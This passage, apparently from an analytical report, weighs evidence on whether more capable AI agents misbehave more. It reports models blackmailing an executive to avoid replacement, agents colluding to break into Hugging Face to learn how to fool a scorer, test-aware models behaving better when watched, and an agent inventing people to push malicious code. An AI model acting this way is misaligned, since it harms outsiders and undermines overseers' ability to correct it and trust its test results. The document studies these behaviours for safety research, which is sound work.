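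So larger models may have firmer preferences and still be unreliable at achieving anything. This is only partly reassuring, because customers pay for reliability and developers work hard to provide it. If developers succeed, the preferences will matter more. But choosing A or B when asked is very different from acting on a preference, and nobody has shown that the models' answers predict what they would do as agents. This study doesn't hold goals fixed either, because the models' rankings may change as they grow.

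### When the lawful options run out

Premise 3 holds that capable agents have lawful means to most of their ends. In a study Anthropic published in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested what models do when they lack such means. They deployed 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies, with access to company e-mail. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced, and learned something embarrassing about him.

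Many of the models blackmailed him. According to the press report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In a summary quoted in the online discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch said that a conflict between the agent's goals and the developers' goals was enough on its own, and so was a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy.

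The obvious criticism is that the models had hardly any acceptable choices. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the researchers designed the experiments this way. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, for example, the model was told that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. Lynch said he tried hundreds of prompts before he got Claude to resort to blackmail, though he was shocked to find that the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

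The 96% rate therefore doesn't show how often AI agents blackmail people at work, and Anthropic itself said that the result was not typical of how people use these models. The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* still defends such tests. Crash tests are useful even though they don't measure how often cars crash, because they show what happens in a crash.

For premise 3, the study is useful mainly as a warning that the premise may depend on whether a model has a decent lawful option. According to the company's summary, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some cases "when that was the only way" to avoid replacement or reach their goals. An employee about to lose his job could look for another one, but the scenario gave the model no comparable option. To find out how much this mattered, researchers would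 have to run the same scenario with a decent lawful option and compare how often the models misbehaved. The study also can't show whether greater ability made the behavior worse, because the 16 models differed in training as well as ability.

Results from later models provide a partial answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the study and what Anthropic has changed since. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the company's test of agentic misalignment, meaning that none of them resorted to blackmail. These include models much more capable than Opus 4, so on this test bad conduct fell as ability rose.

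A perfect score can be misleading if the training resembled the test. Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the test to near zero by training it on similar invented scenarios. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Teaching Claude why* that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. Anthropic then tried training on examples of an AI giving difficult advice, which were quite unlike the test because the AI did not face the dilemma itself. This produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The company expects the lesson to carry over to more situations, which seems plausible because a model can't pass the test by recognising a scenario from this training.

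Outside researchers have had similar results with the old scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompting methods, repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and the models mostly refused. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less well-known scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other problems and describes four kinds of failure in recent agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they show that leading models still misbehave in some high-stakes situations, but not how often.

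### What developers report about successive models

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's cards compare each model with earlier ones, so they are the closest thing to a running record of both ability and behavior.

The record doesn't show that more capable models consistently behave worse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said that the model was broadly more capable than its predecessors and had about the same low rate of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5, though some kinds had increased. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but according to Anthropic it fell short of the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Alignment doesn't always improve with capability, however. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* puts Mythos 5 roughly level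 with Opus 4.8 on alignment and slightly behind the older Mythos Preview, but ahead of every other earlier Claude model.

This pattern would be surprising if ability alone made models behave badly. But Anthropic changed the alignment training along with everything else, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of training. The company was using the same money and often the same staff to make each model both more capable and better behaved. The cards are consistent with two explanations. Ability may have made the models harder to align while better training more than made up for it, or more capable models may be easier to train well because they understand what their developers want.

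*Section 4a*, a reader's summary of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model the company's best-aligned so far "by a significant margin". Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Both can be true, because the model rarely acted on bad intentions but could do more damage when it did. Anthropic thus denied that good average behaviour was enough, even though it had reason to make its product sound safe.

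Developers still assess their own products, with a commercial interest in the result and control over which tests they run and publish. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest, but points out that Anthropic relies largely on AI evaluators from the same model family as the model under test. If the evaluators share that model's blind spots, they may agree with one another and all be wrong. Checks of the model's written reasoning can also miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

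### Models that can tell they are in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi discusses Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use, even when it didn't mention this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that this awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but he predicts that later models will be better at spotting tests and will mention it less.

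The 2025 blackmail study found something similar. Parametric Architecture reports that when researchers asked a model to judge whether its situation was real, it misbehaved more in the runs where it concluded the situation was real. The researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so this is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction.

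Awareness is a particular nuisance for comparisons between more and less capable models, because spotting a test is itself an ability.

*Illustration 9 (invented numbers).* A model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. It recognises 80% of its tests.

Measured rate: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

Its successor has exactly the same two rates but recognises 98% of its tests.

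Measured rate: 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 1.2%

The system card would show that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half. But in real use, both models would misbehave 10% of the time if neither mistook its work for a test.

Clever offenders who escape the police distort crime figures in the same way, though probably not by much. Nobody knows how large the distortion is for AI models. The experiment with Opus 4.6 gives only a rough idea, because the researchers may not have suppressed everything the model used to recognise a test.

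Test awareness makes the low misbehaviour rates in recent system cards harder to interpret than high rates. If awareness mostly improves behaviour, a model that misbehaves in a test has at least shown that it can, so the emergent misalignment results remain fairly reliable. But a model might score near zero because its training worked, because it recognised the test, or because the test didn't include the situations in which it misbehaves, as with the models that misbehaved only when asked for code.

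## What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Laboratory scenarios leave some doubt about what a model would do to real people. Because nobody had planned the break-in, it is better evidence than an experiment of what capable agents will do, though worse evidence of why they do it.

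OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and bring back data that proves it got in. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

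### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to one of the published accounts softened its claims about answer keys.

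The fullest study of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. These agents had worked out the flag by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

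Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The correction to the early reports is therefore mostly a change of emphasis, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists the search for solutions as a primary cause. The counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to sort the transcripts and had little time to check the results. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have been too charitable.

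On either account, the agents' goal was to pass a test. Nothing in the published transcripts suggests that they were trying to gain rank or rule anybody, yet they took control of computers that belonged to someone else. This counts heavily against the idea that an AI will leave other people's property alone unless it wants to dominate them. Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting passwords or shared computing resources, as instrumental convergence would predict. Premise 1 survives because the agents' goal came from the test OpenAI set, not from their intelligence.

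The agents guarded their own prospects less carefully than a simple version of instrumental convergence would suggest. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agreed to go ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from training in which agents work as a team. Clever people in the prisoner's dilemma experiments benefited one another by cooperating, but these agents cooperated at the expense of outsiders, which made the attack larger than any one of them could have managed.

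The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's defence that they were doing exactly what people had asked. Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, although it had found the passwords that the others used against Hugging Face. None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. The agents often knew what was wrong, as Russell expected of a capable system, but they usually went ahead anyway.

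The agents also gained nothing. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Despite their skill at breaking into computers, they were wrong about what they stood to gain, unlike the thieves in economic models of crime.

### The British tests

In the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations or websites during routine safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, which OpenAI says was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

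AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks while connected to the real internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

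Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Comparing runs is fairer, since one agent can take many actions. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs with such actions must be among Mythos 5's 43 (21%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, a gap as wide as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

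In September, AISI reported on a new evaluation, run entirely in simulation, of how often models carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than the company's earlier, less capable models.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering findings of outside testers, although the system card included them. Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI may have trained Astra to respect the sort of boundary that its test measures,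 and that training may not have carried over to the situations that AISI simulated.

Even the British result doesn't show that Astra was more willing to attack than its predecessors, because the number of successful attacks also depends on skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a large increase in hacking skill over Sol.

*Illustration 10 (invented numbers).* Two models each attempt an unsanctioned attack in 40% of runs. The weaker one completes 20% of the attacks it attempts, and the stronger one completes 80%.

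Weaker model: 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

Stronger model: 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

If AISI counted only completed attacks, two equally willing models could have produced its result because one was more skilled. Counting attempts as well would separate willingness from skill. Under either explanation, victims would suffer four times as many successful attacks from the stronger model, so the distinction might not matter to them.

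### Ability, training, faulty tests and missing safeguards

Breaking into Hugging Face clearly required a capable model, since GPT-3 could not have done it however badly OpenAI had trained it or set up the test. But people disagree about how much to blame other causes. LeCun blames leaky test environments. OpenAI blames its training, tasks that offered no safe way to give up, and its failure to apply its usual safeguards, though it also calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do. One of the independent investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot, and adds that it might be the last.

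These explanations are compatible, because an accident may happen only when several causes are present. To find out how much each cause matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the others fixed.

A comparison between tasks comes fairly close to this. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

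(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The same models attempted both kinds of task, with the same training and the same lack of safeguards, so these factors cannot explain the gap. The explanation must be something about the unsolved tasks, either that they were impossible or that agents spent longer on them. According to OpenAI, the agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident.

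AISI had also accidentally set some faulty tasks. In several runs, the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. Such tasks seem to make misconduct much more likely, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI points out that AISI never told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't use their internet access for. This is a fair criticism of the test, though a human contractor wouldn't normally need to be told not to invent people.

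OpenAI later found that models attempting ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure when given the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. This is the best evidence that ability alone was not enough to cause this behavior. But it comes from OpenAI, and because the instructions and software changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert that early would have limited the damage without improving the agents' behavior.

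The evidence on training is harder to interpret. During a training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages both became more frequent. OpenAI says that training reinforced the cheating, but models also become more capable as they train, so either the reinforcement or the added capability could have caused the increase. A better experiment would start with two identical copies of a model, reward cheating in only one, and compare them once they were equally capable.

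METR had argued that investigators should find out whether particular training runs cause this sort of misconduct, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. They also couldn't query the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

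Comparisons between different models are the weakest evidence about the effect of ability. Mythos 5 and Sol come from different companies, and OpenAI changed Astra's alignment training while making the model more capable. The order can also change with the test. In an earlier set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In the July incident, however, an Anthropic model misbehaved more. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would need to give a weaker and a stronger model with the same alignment training the same impossible tasks, with the same safeguards switched off. Nobody has published such a comparison for these incidents.

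### Incidents without a denominator

Copies of the research model made up 95% of the attackers, but judging whether it is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol requires knowing how many copies of each were running. If OpenAI had launched 19 copies of the research model for every copy of Sol, the two would have joined the attack at the same rate.

The same problem makes it hard to say how common the misconduct was. About 700 agents joined the attack, but the proportion depends on which agents you include in the total.

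| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- |
| All the agents launched, if there were 90,000 | 0.8% |
| All the agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| The 1,200 or so that used the message board | 58% |
| The 533 already established on the board when the attack began | over 90% |

These figures can be used truthfully to reassure people or to alarm them, because nearly all the agents stayed out of it, but nearly all those that had the means and the company of other agents joined in. The last row is more relevant to what a capable agent does when it gets the opportunity, but those agents were influencing one another, so their actions are closer to one large event than to 500 separate ones.

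Defenders of the argument from geniuses can point to the enormous amount of ordinary work that AI models do without any reported trouble. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This does count for something, because if agents attacked strangers whenever they had a spare moment, people would have noticed. But a model that is translating a menu has no reason to break into anything and usually no means of doing so. Adding a billion translated menus to the record makes the rate of misconduct look tiny without revealing anything about an agent that is stuck on a hard task and has found someone else's password. The useful figure is

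rate = harmful actions / occasions on which the agent had a reason and the means to take them.

Nobody has counted those occasions in ordinary use, and the number of harmful actions is also uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the company didn't connect its models to the attack until 20 July. If a leading AI company can overlook such signs in its own laboratory, an ordinary business could easily overlook something smaller. But a list of incidents from safety tests exaggerates the danger in everyday use, because testers deliberately choose difficult tasks and switch off safeguards.

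OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* comes closest to giving a total number of everyday tasks against which misconduct could be counted. It cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, as evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. A large sample of realistic work is much more informative than a list of anecdotes, but even 54,000 tasks can't rule out rare misconduct. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in every 18,000 tasks, a sample of that size would still have a 5% chance of containing no cases. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have about 56 cases a day.
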